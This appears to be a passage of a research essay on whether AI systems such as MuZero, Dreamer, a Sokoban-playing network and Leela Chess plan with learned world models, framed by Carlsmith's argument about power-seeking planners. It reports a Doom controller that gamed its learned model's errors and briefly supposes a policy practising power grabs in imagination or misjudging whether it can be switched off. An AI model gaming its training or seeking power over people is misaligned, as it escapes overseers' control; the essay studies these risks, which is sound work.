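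The formula that guides the search shows why the hints help so much. At each step the search follows the action with the highest score, which is approximately

average value so far + 1.25 × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *P* is the network's probability for the action, *n* is how often the search has tried it, and *N* is how often it has tried all of them together. Suppose it has tried one action 91 times, with an average value of 0.6, and another 9 times, with an average of 0.5. If *P* is 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the scores are about 0.71 and 0.75, so the search tries the second action next. If *P* is 0.98 and 0.02, the scores are about 0.73 and 0.53, and the search stays with the first. An action that the policy rarely takes gets little attention, and those are the actions about which the model is least reliable.

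He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model may help mostly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and only a little by finding better plans. They cite an earlier study in which planning at test time added little in most domains, though in their own experiments agents did substantially better when they searched than when they acted on the network's first suggestion. They tested only three small tasks and warn against extending the results to other kinds of model. The Go result, where MuZero did as well with its learned model as with the perfect rules, doesn't contradict them, because MuZero still used its policy prior in that test.

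A learned model can meet the definition as fully as a simulator and still predict much less accurately in new situations. The game rules AlphaZero plans with are as accurate for a move nobody has ever played as for a standard opening. A first attempt to gain power over people would be a new kind of plan, and a planner with a learned model like MuZero's might misjudge it.

### Dreamer practises in imagination

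Dreamer learns a *latent dynamics model*, which predicts changes in the network's compressed description of the environment, not in raw images. In earlier Dreamers, according to *DreamTest* (2026), one part of the model infers the current description from the agent's observations during training, while another part learns to predict that description without the current observation. Once the second part predicts well enough, the model can run without observations. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next description and the reward, and the policy picks again. Dreamer improves its policy on these imagined sequences, called rollouts.

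Unlike MuZero's, these models usually learn to reconstruct what the agent sees. They therefore capture more about the world, but the extra information isn't always useful. Zenke Lab argues in *New paper* (2026) that reconstruction can draw an agent's attention to visually rich detail that is irrelevant to its task. The paper's announcement introduces Dreamer-CDP, a variant that doesn't reconstruct pixels.

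The third generation of Dreamer came out in 2023 and appeared in *Nature* in 2025. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) presented it as a general algorithm for many kinds of task. It learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds without playing. It learned only from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, along with their mouse and keyboard actions.

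In training, the model first learned to predict the video, then the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. Finally, with most of the network frozen, the policy practised inside the model and learned to get more predicted reward than imitation alone would bring. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap then tested the agent for an hour in each of 1,000 new Minecraft worlds. It found diamonds in 0.7% of them and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. An agent built on a general vision and language model made the pickaxe 11% of the time. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to find a diamond.

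Dreamer 4's model is more clearly a model of the world, in this case Minecraft, than MuZero's. It learned mostly from watching video. When the researchers kept the record of actions for only 100 hours of video, the model still got at least 85% of the improvement in accuracy that the full record brings. In another test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape. The model could still predict much of what actions would do in the Nether, a lava-filled underworld it had seen only in videos without recorded actions. This result is more encouraging about unfamiliar situations than what He and colleagues found for MuZero, but the test measured the accuracy of images over 16 steps, not the value of a long plan.

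There doesn't seem to be an official Dreamer 5. Hafner and Yan have left DeepMind to found Embo. Faisal reports in *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed* (2026) that Embo is training world models for humanoid robots on internet video.

### A policy that no longer consults its model

When a Dreamer agent plays the real game, it compresses its observations, and the policy turns the result directly into an action. It is hard to say whether this is planning "on the basis of models of the world". The policy learned from a model, but the agent doesn't use that model to predict and compare outcomes when it acts.

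The earlier racing agent in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) shows the difficulty more clearly. One part of the agent compressed each image, another predicted the next compressed image, and a controller with only 867 parameters chose how to steer, accelerate and brake. Given only the compressed image, the controller drove unsteadily and scored 632 on average. Given the predictor's internal state as well, it averaged 906, enough to solve the task. Ha and Schmidhuber write that the agent doesn't need to plan ahead, and they compare it with a baseball batter, who has no time to consider alternatives and swings by instinct.

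The racing controller uses a model when it acts, but only for information about what is coming. It never compares the predicted results of steering left and steering right. Dreamer 4's policy is similar, because it reads the internal activations of the network that holds the world model.

Suppose we train a policy in imagination at the fork, and then somebody cuts the reward on the left from 10 to 5. The finished policy keeps going left, just as the habit-follower does. But if we correct the reward in the model and train the policy again, it can learn to go right without any real trips, whereas the habit-follower needed about seven. So the policy, the model and the training procedure together behave like a slow planner, even though the policy alone behaves like a set of habits.

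Whether such a system meets Carlsmith's definition therefore depends on what its developers deploy. If the agent keeps correcting its model and retraining its policy while it works, the whole system qualifies, since he allows several components to add up to one planner. If they deploy only the finished policy, it probably doesn't qualify, unless the network has learned to plan internally, as some networks with no separate model may do. MuZero can fall on either side, because the same weights can be used with search, as a planner, or without it, as something closer to a set of habits. In Atari games it played well even with its search reduced to a single simulation, which amounts to acting on the network's initial output, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search.

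Other agents keep imagining outcomes after training. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a single model that proposes an action, generates an image of the likely result, and uses the image to continue or revise its plan before acting. Reinforcement learning then teaches it when to imagine further alternatives. This fully qualifies as planning with a learned model.

A policy that fails the definition could still be dangerous. People would notice the early attempts of Garfinkel's would-be Bond villain, but when a policy trains in imagination, those attempts happen inside the model. Dreamer 4 trained without playing the real game, then found diamonds in it. In principle, a policy could practise gaining power in the same way, as long as the model accurately predicted how the relevant people and institutions would respond.

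### Small errors and optimisers that find them

It is difficult for a learned model to stay accurate over many steps. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, a 50-step rollout has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of containing no errors. Over the 24,000 actions it takes to find a diamond, even 99.99% accuracy would leave only about 9% of rollouts free of error. This calculation is crude because many errors don't matter, while others make the next error more likely by leaving the model to predict from a situation that could never have arisen.

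Planners have ways to avoid needing such long rollouts. MuZero searches only a limited number of steps ahead, uses its value estimate for everything beyond, and searches again from a real observation after each action. Dreamer 4 also learns a value estimate for rewards beyond the end of its imagined sequences. During generation, it adds a little noise to its record of past frames to reduce the effect of its own small errors. Human players completed 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks inside the model, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. However, its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

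Random errors in a model do more harm when a planner searches through its estimates, because the planner tends to pick plans with overestimated values. Suppose that 100 plans are all worth 10 points, and that a model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking plan will then appear to be worth about 15. A planner will pick that plan even though it is no better than the others, and the overestimate tends to grow as the planner considers more plans.

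Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a version of the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to stay alive. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that in early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. It could also make fireballs already in the air disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. Training had rewarded the controller for surviving in the model, and it survived by steering the model into situations where its predictions were wrong.

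They fixed this by making the model's predictions more random, so that the controller couldn't rely on any particular flaw. In the conference version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a controller trained this way survived for an average of 1,092 time steps in the real game, well above the 750 needed to solve it. It did better in the game than in the model because the added randomness had made the model harder.

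Another remedy is to keep the system close to behaviour it has data on. MuZero's policy prior does this as a side effect, while Dreamer 4 deliberately penalises drifting too far from a frozen copy of the policy that imitated human players. A grab for power would usually be far from anything in the training data, so such measures should discourage it, along with tricks that work only in the learned model. But they also discourage good new strategies, which gives developers a reason to relax them as their models improve.

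## Can a system trained without a model still plan with one?

A network may learn to predict what its actions will do even if nobody gave it a model or trained it to build one. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player must push every box in a warehouse onto a target. The usual research version has an 8 × 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable.

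### A network that behaves like a planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC on 900,000 Sokoban levels. DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and the network updates these numbers several times before each move. The most studied version has three layers and runs through all of them three times per move. Training was model-free. The network was rewarded for getting boxes onto targets and finishing levels, and no part of it was trained to predict the next position.

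Guez and colleagues studied DRC's behaviour without looking inside the network. They tested whether it could handle new situations, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time, as they expected of an agent that plans. After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of levels it had never seen. I2A, an agent that simulates the future with a model, solved 84% in the same set-up. DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but it did just 3.5% worse with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Waiting shouldn't help a system that only reacts to what it sees, because the board stays the same.

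### Reading the plan off the network

A large collection of good habits might produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for a plan inside a DRC network. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually define decision-time planning as the use of an explicit world model, which would exclude DRC from the start. Bush and colleagues require only that an agent predict the consequences of its actions, by whatever method. On their account, an agent plans if it

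- forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions,
- evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- acts under their influence.

This is about as permissive as Carlsmith's definition.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The possible answers to each question were up, down, left, right and never. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict these answers from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The simplest probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. It had 32 × 5 = 160 adjustable weights, far too few to work out how to play Sokoban.

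They scored the probes with F1, which is 1 for a probe that finds every case and raises no false alarms. In the second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A similar probe that was given only the contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. That comparison is a little unfair, because the contents of one square reveal almost nothing about where a box will go. When both kinds of probe were given a 3 × 3 patch, the network probe still scored 0.93 or 0.94, while the board probe scored 0.40 to 0.42.

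A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. During play, the researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only when the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with random patterns of about the same size.

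| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The plan also explains why waiting helps. Standing still for five steps gives the network 15 extra runs through its layers, and over those runs the plan read by the probes came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. Bush and colleagues also found, using copies of the network saved early in training, that extra time began to help at about the stage when the probes could read the plan well.

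The network builds each plan forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until the two parts meet, and it can build several plans at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard way of finding a path by searching from both ends. In one level, the network first planned to push a box to a target by the shortest route, which went through a corridor. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few runs later, the network had switched to a longer route around the corridor. In other levels, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then found a different target for one of them.

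These examples are the main evidence for the researchers' second condition, that the network evaluates its plans. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the other two conditions because it comes from watching plans change in levels they designed to make such changes easy to see.

### How the network represents a push

A network can have a plan without having compared it with any other. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) call a sequence of future actions a plan, and reserve "search" for generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. They found strong evidence of a plan in their DRC network. On hard levels, a probe could predict over 90% of box movements up to 50 steps ahead. Editing the plan often changed where a box went, but seemed less likely to do so when the edit would have left the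 box stuck against a wall.

They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. During these circles, the plan improves about 60% more per step than at comparable moments. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The circles seem to give the agent more time to plan. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical account of how such behaviour could arise. In this account, model-free training can favour steps that change only the agent's internal state, if the change leads to better actions afterwards.

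The evidence for search was much weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find a number in the network that represented the value of each plan. The levels on which the network needed to wait longer also weren't the ones on which a standard search algorithm has to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improves a single plan rather than comparing several.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory contains channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. In one channel, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will move right. Small sets of weights, called kernels, then extend the path. If a box will move right from one square, a kernel raises the number for "right" on the next square along. The kernel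 therefore encodes part of the game's transition function, that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, although nobody trained the network to predict this.

Other weights put negative numbers where a path runs into a wall. The kernels carry these numbers back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can grow instead. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. The network therefore seems to choose between plans, although it doesn't add up the reward each would bring.

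Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the network had stored from one step to the next. Erasing it in the 59 channels that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by about 58%, while erasing it in the 37 other channels cut the share by about 11%. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but they got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the kernels that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. They found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks they had trained separately.

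By Carlsmith's "close enough" standard, this looks like planning on the basis of a model, because the network predicts where pushes lead and uses those predictions to pick a route. The model is implicit, spread through weights that also serve other functions, and covers little beyond walls, boxes and targets.

### Chess networks that look ahead

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modeled on AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with tree search. Without the search, the network processes a position once and picks a move, and it still plays very well. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether the network considers later moves when it picks one this way (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to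 take it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4.

Jenner and colleagues changed one small detail of each position, such as where a single piece stood, and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the activations for one square from the altered version into the original. Copying those for the square of White's second move, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. On average, it weakened the network's preference for the right first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero was enough to cut a 50% preference to 18% or less. A probe could also predict White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy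 of the network with random weights.

Their experiments followed only one line of play, so they couldn't show that the network compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network does consider alternative lines. In some positions it processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, but this look-ahead varies a great deal between positions.

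Looking ahead doesn't guarantee that the network plays the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final layer replaced it. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, but the right move was usually a sacrifice, and the later layers favour safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened that tendency, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

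In these puzzles, Leela's network has what Carlsmith would call the ability to plan, but its move comes from something more like a habit. An engineer who found only the look-ahead would predict the wrong move, but would underestimate what the network can work out if they judged it by the move alone.

Chess networks answer this section's question less directly than DRC does, because they were trained on the output of programs that plan with a model, while DRC had no planner to copy. Leela's network learned to imitate the results of tree search that used the exact rules of chess. In 2024, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, by Anian Ruoss and colleagues, described a similar network that plays without search but was trained on evaluations from Stockfish, which does search. Jenner and colleagues think this network may also have learned to look ahead. The chess networks therefore show that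 a system can learn planning from a planner and then do some of it in a single pass.

### The revaluation test

Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals, since a rat that presses a lever for food may expect the food or may press from habit. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with no lever present, they made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets. When the lever came back, these rats pressed it less than the others did. The lever gave no pellets during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing led to food they now disliked. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. In a later experiment, rats trained for much longer kept pressing even after the pellets had been paired with illness, apparently from habit.

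This is the revaluation test: change what an outcome is worth, and see whether behaviour changes before the animal has any new experience of the action. It is a good test for habits, but an animal or machine can pass some versions of it without being able to plan. In 1993, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan described a method that does this, called the successor representation. For each place, it stores how often the animal can expect to visit every other place afterwards if it behaves as usual. If M(*s*, *s′*) is the expected number of visits to *s′* after starting at *s*, and R(*s′*) is the reward there, the value of *s* is

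V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *s′*) R(*s′*), summed over all places *s′*.

(The full version gives later visits less weight.)

Suppose a rat starts each day in front of two doors. The red door opens into a hall that leads to a kitchen with 10 pieces of food. The blue door opens onto stairs that lead to a cellar with 1 piece. The rat usually takes the red door. One day an experimenter changes something, then carries the rat straight to the changed part of the house to see it, and only afterwards puts it back in front of the doors. In each of these cases, the rat should now choose blue:

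| What changes | Stored score for each door | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kitchen's and cellar's food change places | red | blue | blue |
| The hall now leads to the cellar, and the stairs to the kitchen | red | red | blue |
| An attic off the stairs, which the rat has never entered, now holds 50 pieces | red | red | blue |

The successor representation handles the first change because it stores visits and rewards separately. The red door still leads to the kitchen, and the kitchen is now worth 1. It fails the second because its entry for the red door still predicts a visit to the kitchen, and the rat would have to go through the doors again to correct it. It fails the third because the rat never goes to the attic, so the expected number of visits is 0, and 0 × 50 is 0. A planner has a model of where each door and staircase leads, and computes the rest from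 it. In an experiment published in 2017 by Ida Momennejad and colleagues, people adjusted better to moved rewards than to moved routes, which suggests that humans may partly rely on something like the successor representation.

A system that stores only where its usual behaviour leads has no reason to expect to gain power over people if it has never done so before, however much that power would help it. The revaluation test that matters for Carlsmith's argument therefore involves a new route or a new destination, and passing an easier version would be weak evidence that his argument applies to the system.

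Researchers can't run the rats' test on DRC in its original form. The network's weights don't change during play and its input is just the board, so nothing can signal that a target has lost its value. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test with routes. In the middle of a level, they added a wall that blocked the obvious path for a box, and the plan changed to go around it. In other levels they removed a wall, and the plan changed to use the gap. An agent relying on a successor representation learned for the original layout would have kept to the old route. But the changes appeared in DRC's input, and it had trained on hundreds of thousands of different layouts, so this test was easier than the rats'. A change to the rules would be harder. If each push suddenly moved a box two squares, the kernels would presumably still predict a move of one.

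### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still say that the networks don't plan. Sokoban is played on a grid, and DRC's memory is a grid of the same shape, so extending a path one square at a time until it reaches a box takes only a simple local rule. Water flowing through a maze also follows a local rule, and it doesn't plan. Leela's knowledge of how pieces move may likewise be a set of heuristics that happen to involve the squares of later moves.

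But this argument would also rule out search algorithms and human thinking, which also consist of simple steps. Water, by contrast, flows into a channel even if doing so will block a second stream. Simple steps can count as planning if together they produce predictions that guide action in new situations, and there is good evidence that DRC's steps do. DRC forms plans in levels with more boxes than it trained on, and even in levels from which Bush and colleagues had removed the agent, though it sometimes later loses the plans it forms without the agent.

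Probes raise a different worry, because the researchers choose what to look for. Someone who trains enough probes on a large network will find something that resembles a plan. Bush and colleagues partly answer this by reporting a guess that failed. They tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, one for each upcoming step. Probes for this list did only a little better than probes that read the board, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the probes that succeeded. The path channels are stronger evidence, because Taufeeque and colleagues could read the plan directly from them without training a probe, and used what they had learned to make the network solve a much larger puzzle.

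The sceptic's best point is that the evidence is narrow. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more ordinary type of network, and preliminary signs in a simplified version of Pac-Man. But they say it remains unanswered "whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment". In Sokoban, the whole world is visible, nothing happens by chance, and every level rewards looking ahead. Most of the situations that worry Carlsmith have none of these features. DRC shows that model-free training can produce a planner, but not how often it does, so we should be unsure whether a system labelled "model-free" plans.

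### What would settle AlphaStar

AlphaStar can carry out long strategies in StarCraft, but this is weak evidence that it plans, because it could have copied the strategies from human games without representing what they were for. DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2019 that AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. During the second stage, DeepMind often gave it a summary of a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which to construct buildings, and rewarded it for following that strategy.

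The work on Sokoban suggests a different test. Suppose AlphaStar is building an army that it will use five minutes later. Researchers could train probes to predict from its activations where and when the army will attack, and compare them with probes given only the game and the strategy AlphaStar was following. If the activation probes did much better, researchers could edit the target in the activations and see what else changed. If AlphaStar plans, its scouting, choice of troops and base defence should change to suit the new target, but if it runs on habits, the edit might redirect only the army.

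They could then run a revaluation test with a new route, for example by blocking the only road to the enemy's base early in a game, where AlphaStar can see the roadblock, on a map unlike any it trained on. A planner should start building aircraft well before its army reaches the roadblock. If AlphaStar reacted only after its army got there, that would suggest habit. The change should be one the network can detect. If DeepMind secretly doubled the strength of an enemy unit, even an excellent planner would carry on as before, because its model would be out of date.

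AlphaStar might well pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, it could plan battles a few seconds ahead but follow learned routines for anything longer, which would make it an agentic planner over seconds but not over minutes. Carlsmith's definition allows for this, but the longer timescale matters more for his argument, because gaining power over people usually takes more than a few seconds.

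## Does general competence guarantee a world model?

Probing AlphaStar's activations could show whether AlphaStar plans, but we would have to start again with the next system. One theorem covers a whole class of agents, whatever is inside them. In *General agents need world models*, the conference version of *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, we can calculate its environment's transition function, to within a known error, just from what the agent would do when given each goal. The good regulator theorem seems similar but establishes much less.

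### What the agent has to be good at

The theorem applies to simple environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

A goal consists of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action in that state, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. It can require several sub-goals in order, and it can allow alternative sequences. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen and then the living room, in either order, before returning to its charger. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is 3 for this robot.

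The agent has to satisfy a regret bound, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible performance. For every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let P̂ be the estimate we calculate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any *n* above 1,

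|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0) on goals up to depth 51, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.10. If δ is instead 0.5, so that the agent may succeed only half as often as a perfect one, the error is at most 0.14.

### Making the agent bet

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often a sticking door opens when a robot pushes it. We give the robot an either-or goal:

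- flash a green light, then push the door 25 times, with the door opening at most 10 times, or
- flash a red light, then push the door 25 times, with the door opening more than 10 times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its best strategy is to bet on the more likely outcome. We then ask again with other numbers in place of 10. A perfect robot flashes red when the number is low and green when it is high. It switches near the median number of openings, which is about 25*P*. If it first flashes green at 15, the door opens about 60% of the time.

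Each push takes two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for what the door does. With the light, the total is 51 sub-goals, the depth used in the calculation above. A robot with a δ of 0.5 can bet on an outcome with a one-in-three chance when the alternative has a two-in-three chance. It may therefore switch bets at some distance from the median, which makes our estimate less accurate.

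The method works badly for rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, the error bound for a perfect robot at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability. A door that opens less than about 2.7% of the time will probably stay shut for all 25 pushes, so a perfect robot places the same bets on every such door, including one that never opens. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would require a robot that is perfect at goals about 2,000 sub-goals deep. An agent can therefore be very competent by this measure and still be unable to distinguish an alarm that fails once in a thousand times from one that never fails.

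The proof uses only bets like these, about 25 for each combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations, so about 50,000 bets would be enough to recover the whole transition function.

If we only ever ask the robot to be in a certain place one step from now, it has to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely. It will push the door whether pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 50%, or pushing works 2% of the time and pulling 1%. In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent that considers only its next step may put no limit on any single transition probability. The robot's choice does reveal that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling, but either probability alone could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

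### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. For the most experienced agents, the error was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 600, so going beyond depth 50 made little difference. The remaining error presumably came from gaps in the agents' own knowledge, which the method can't fill.

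None of these agents met the theorem's condition, because each failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. The method still worked because the agents did well enough on average.

However, every agent in the experiment already had an explicit model and planned with it. The recovery method used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behavior alone. It doesn't test whether competence produces a model in an agent that started without one. DRC, the Sokoban network, would be a more interesting subject, but it can pursue only one kind of goal, so researchers can't test how it would choose between others.

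### Luck, hidden states and unfamiliar buildings

Three papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good average performance on the bets instead of competence at every goal, which fits what happened in the experiment. As a result, it limits only the average error. An agent could be right about 1,990 of the 2,000 transitions and badly wrong about the ten that decide whether anyone can switch it off. No theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions that, in Nayebi's words, are "never tested by the goals".

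The original theorem also assumes that the agent never acts at random. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its light can satisfy the regret bound on these bets with δ = 0.5 while knowing nothing about the door. In each bet the two chances add up to 1, so the robot wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible robot. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that randomising agents must still reveal the transition function if δ is below 0.5, but the guarantee is weaker. For a perfect agent, 25 pushes and a probability of 0.5, the maximum error rises from 0.10 to about 0.18.

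Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. We could ask the robot to bet either that the door will open several times in a row or that it will stick on the first push. If the door opens 80% of the time, seven openings in a row (21%) are more likely than sticking on the first push (20%), but eight in a row (17%) are not. A perfect robot would therefore bet on seven openings but not on eight, and from that switch we can infer that the door opens between about 79.7% and 81.2% of the time.

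Real agents rarely see everything that matters, and the new results seem to conflict on such agents. Cifuentes proves that the theorem holds even for an agent to which every state looks the same. To place its bet, a blind robot needs to know the door's probability, but nothing else about the building. It can then wander at random, because with no time limit it will eventually have pushed the door 25 times, and it can achieve the goal without noticing.

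The result depends on stating goals in terms of the true state. If everything looks the same to the robot and its goals concern only what it observes, it can perform perfectly without knowing any of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking longer might also invalidate the result, since random wandering would no longer be good enough.

Nayebi states the tests in terms of observations, and concludes that good performance under partial observability doesn't by itself determine the transition function, because different hidden workings can produce exactly the same observations. Good performance does require memory. If two histories call for clearly different bets about what the agent will observe next, an agent that bets well has to remember which history it has had.

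The agent may also not know which environment it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to work this out from experience, whereas the agent in Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem about causal models is told what has changed. For example, a robot might always come to a junction that looks the same in two buildings, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. It loses 10 points for a wrong turn. If its average score is within 1 point of the best possible in each building, it can turn the wrong way at most 10% of the time in either. Its memory at the junction must therefore usually differ between the buildings, because with the same memory it would behave the same way in both.

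A single bit of memory would be enough for that but would reveal very little about either building. Yamin and colleagues accept this, and prove that the transition function can be decoded from the agent's memory only under a further condition. The memory must be good enough to predict the agent's best possible score on a set of extra goals, each testing a prediction about the next step. The result seems to depend mostly on that condition, since a memory good enough to predict everything each action will do next is already close to being a world model.

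### How much one goal reveals

Most systems in earlier sections have a single goal, such as winning at Go or getting every box onto a target. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much we could learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for just one reward.

They consider policies that always take the same action in the same state. With *n* states (*n* no longer means depth) and *m* actions, there are *mⁿ* such policies. At first we know nothing about the environment, so we treat every possible transition function as equally likely. If we take an environment in which one policy is best and swap the effects of some of the actions, we get an environment in which another policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are so rare that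 they make no difference. When we learn which policy is optimal, we can rule out all but one part in *mⁿ* of the possibilities. That gives us

log₂(*mⁿ*) = *n* log₂ *m* bits,

where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy supplies 20 × 2.32, or about 46 bits. The full transition function has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters, since the 20 probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. That is about one bit for every 41 parameters, and each parameter is a real number that would take infinitely many bits to specify exactly.

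The figure of 46 bits holds whichever reward the agent maximises, as long as some states are worth more than others. It holds even for an agent that maximises only the reward from its next step, provided that it might start in any state. This is consistent with the second theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the 46 bits only record which of five actions is best in each of 20 states and leave each individual probability almost entirely undetermined.

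The 46 bits measure what an outsider can learn from the policy, which may be much less than the agent knows. At the fork with two rewards, the planner knew much more than the habit-follower, but both went left, which showed us only that left was better. A system with one goal may have a complete model of its environment, but we can't infer this from how well it pursues that goal.

The exact figure applies only to perfect agents that have no memory and never act at random, and it assumes that our initial beliefs don't favour any action over another. Harwood and colleagues also make no claim about the form in which an agent holds the information.

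### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. The conference version's title says that general agents "need" world models, while the later title says that they "contain" them. "Contain" is closer to what they prove, because "need" suggests that the agent couldn't do its job without consulting a model.

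Even the word "contain" may be too strong. A machine could look up which light to flash in a table of 50,000 entries, one for each bet, and then wander at random. By Cifuentes's argument about the blind robot, this machine would do as well as any agent could at every one of those goals. We could recover the whole transition function from its choices, even though nothing in the machine compares the consequences of different actions. It would still wander at random if told to go straight to the kitchen.

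The machine contains a model only in the sense that a tide table contains the length of the lunar month. An astronomer could calculate that length from the times of high water, but a sailor can use the table to decide when to leave harbour without predicting the moon's motion. Carlsmith's definition requires a planner to act on its predictions, so information that only an outsider can extract doesn't meet the requirement.

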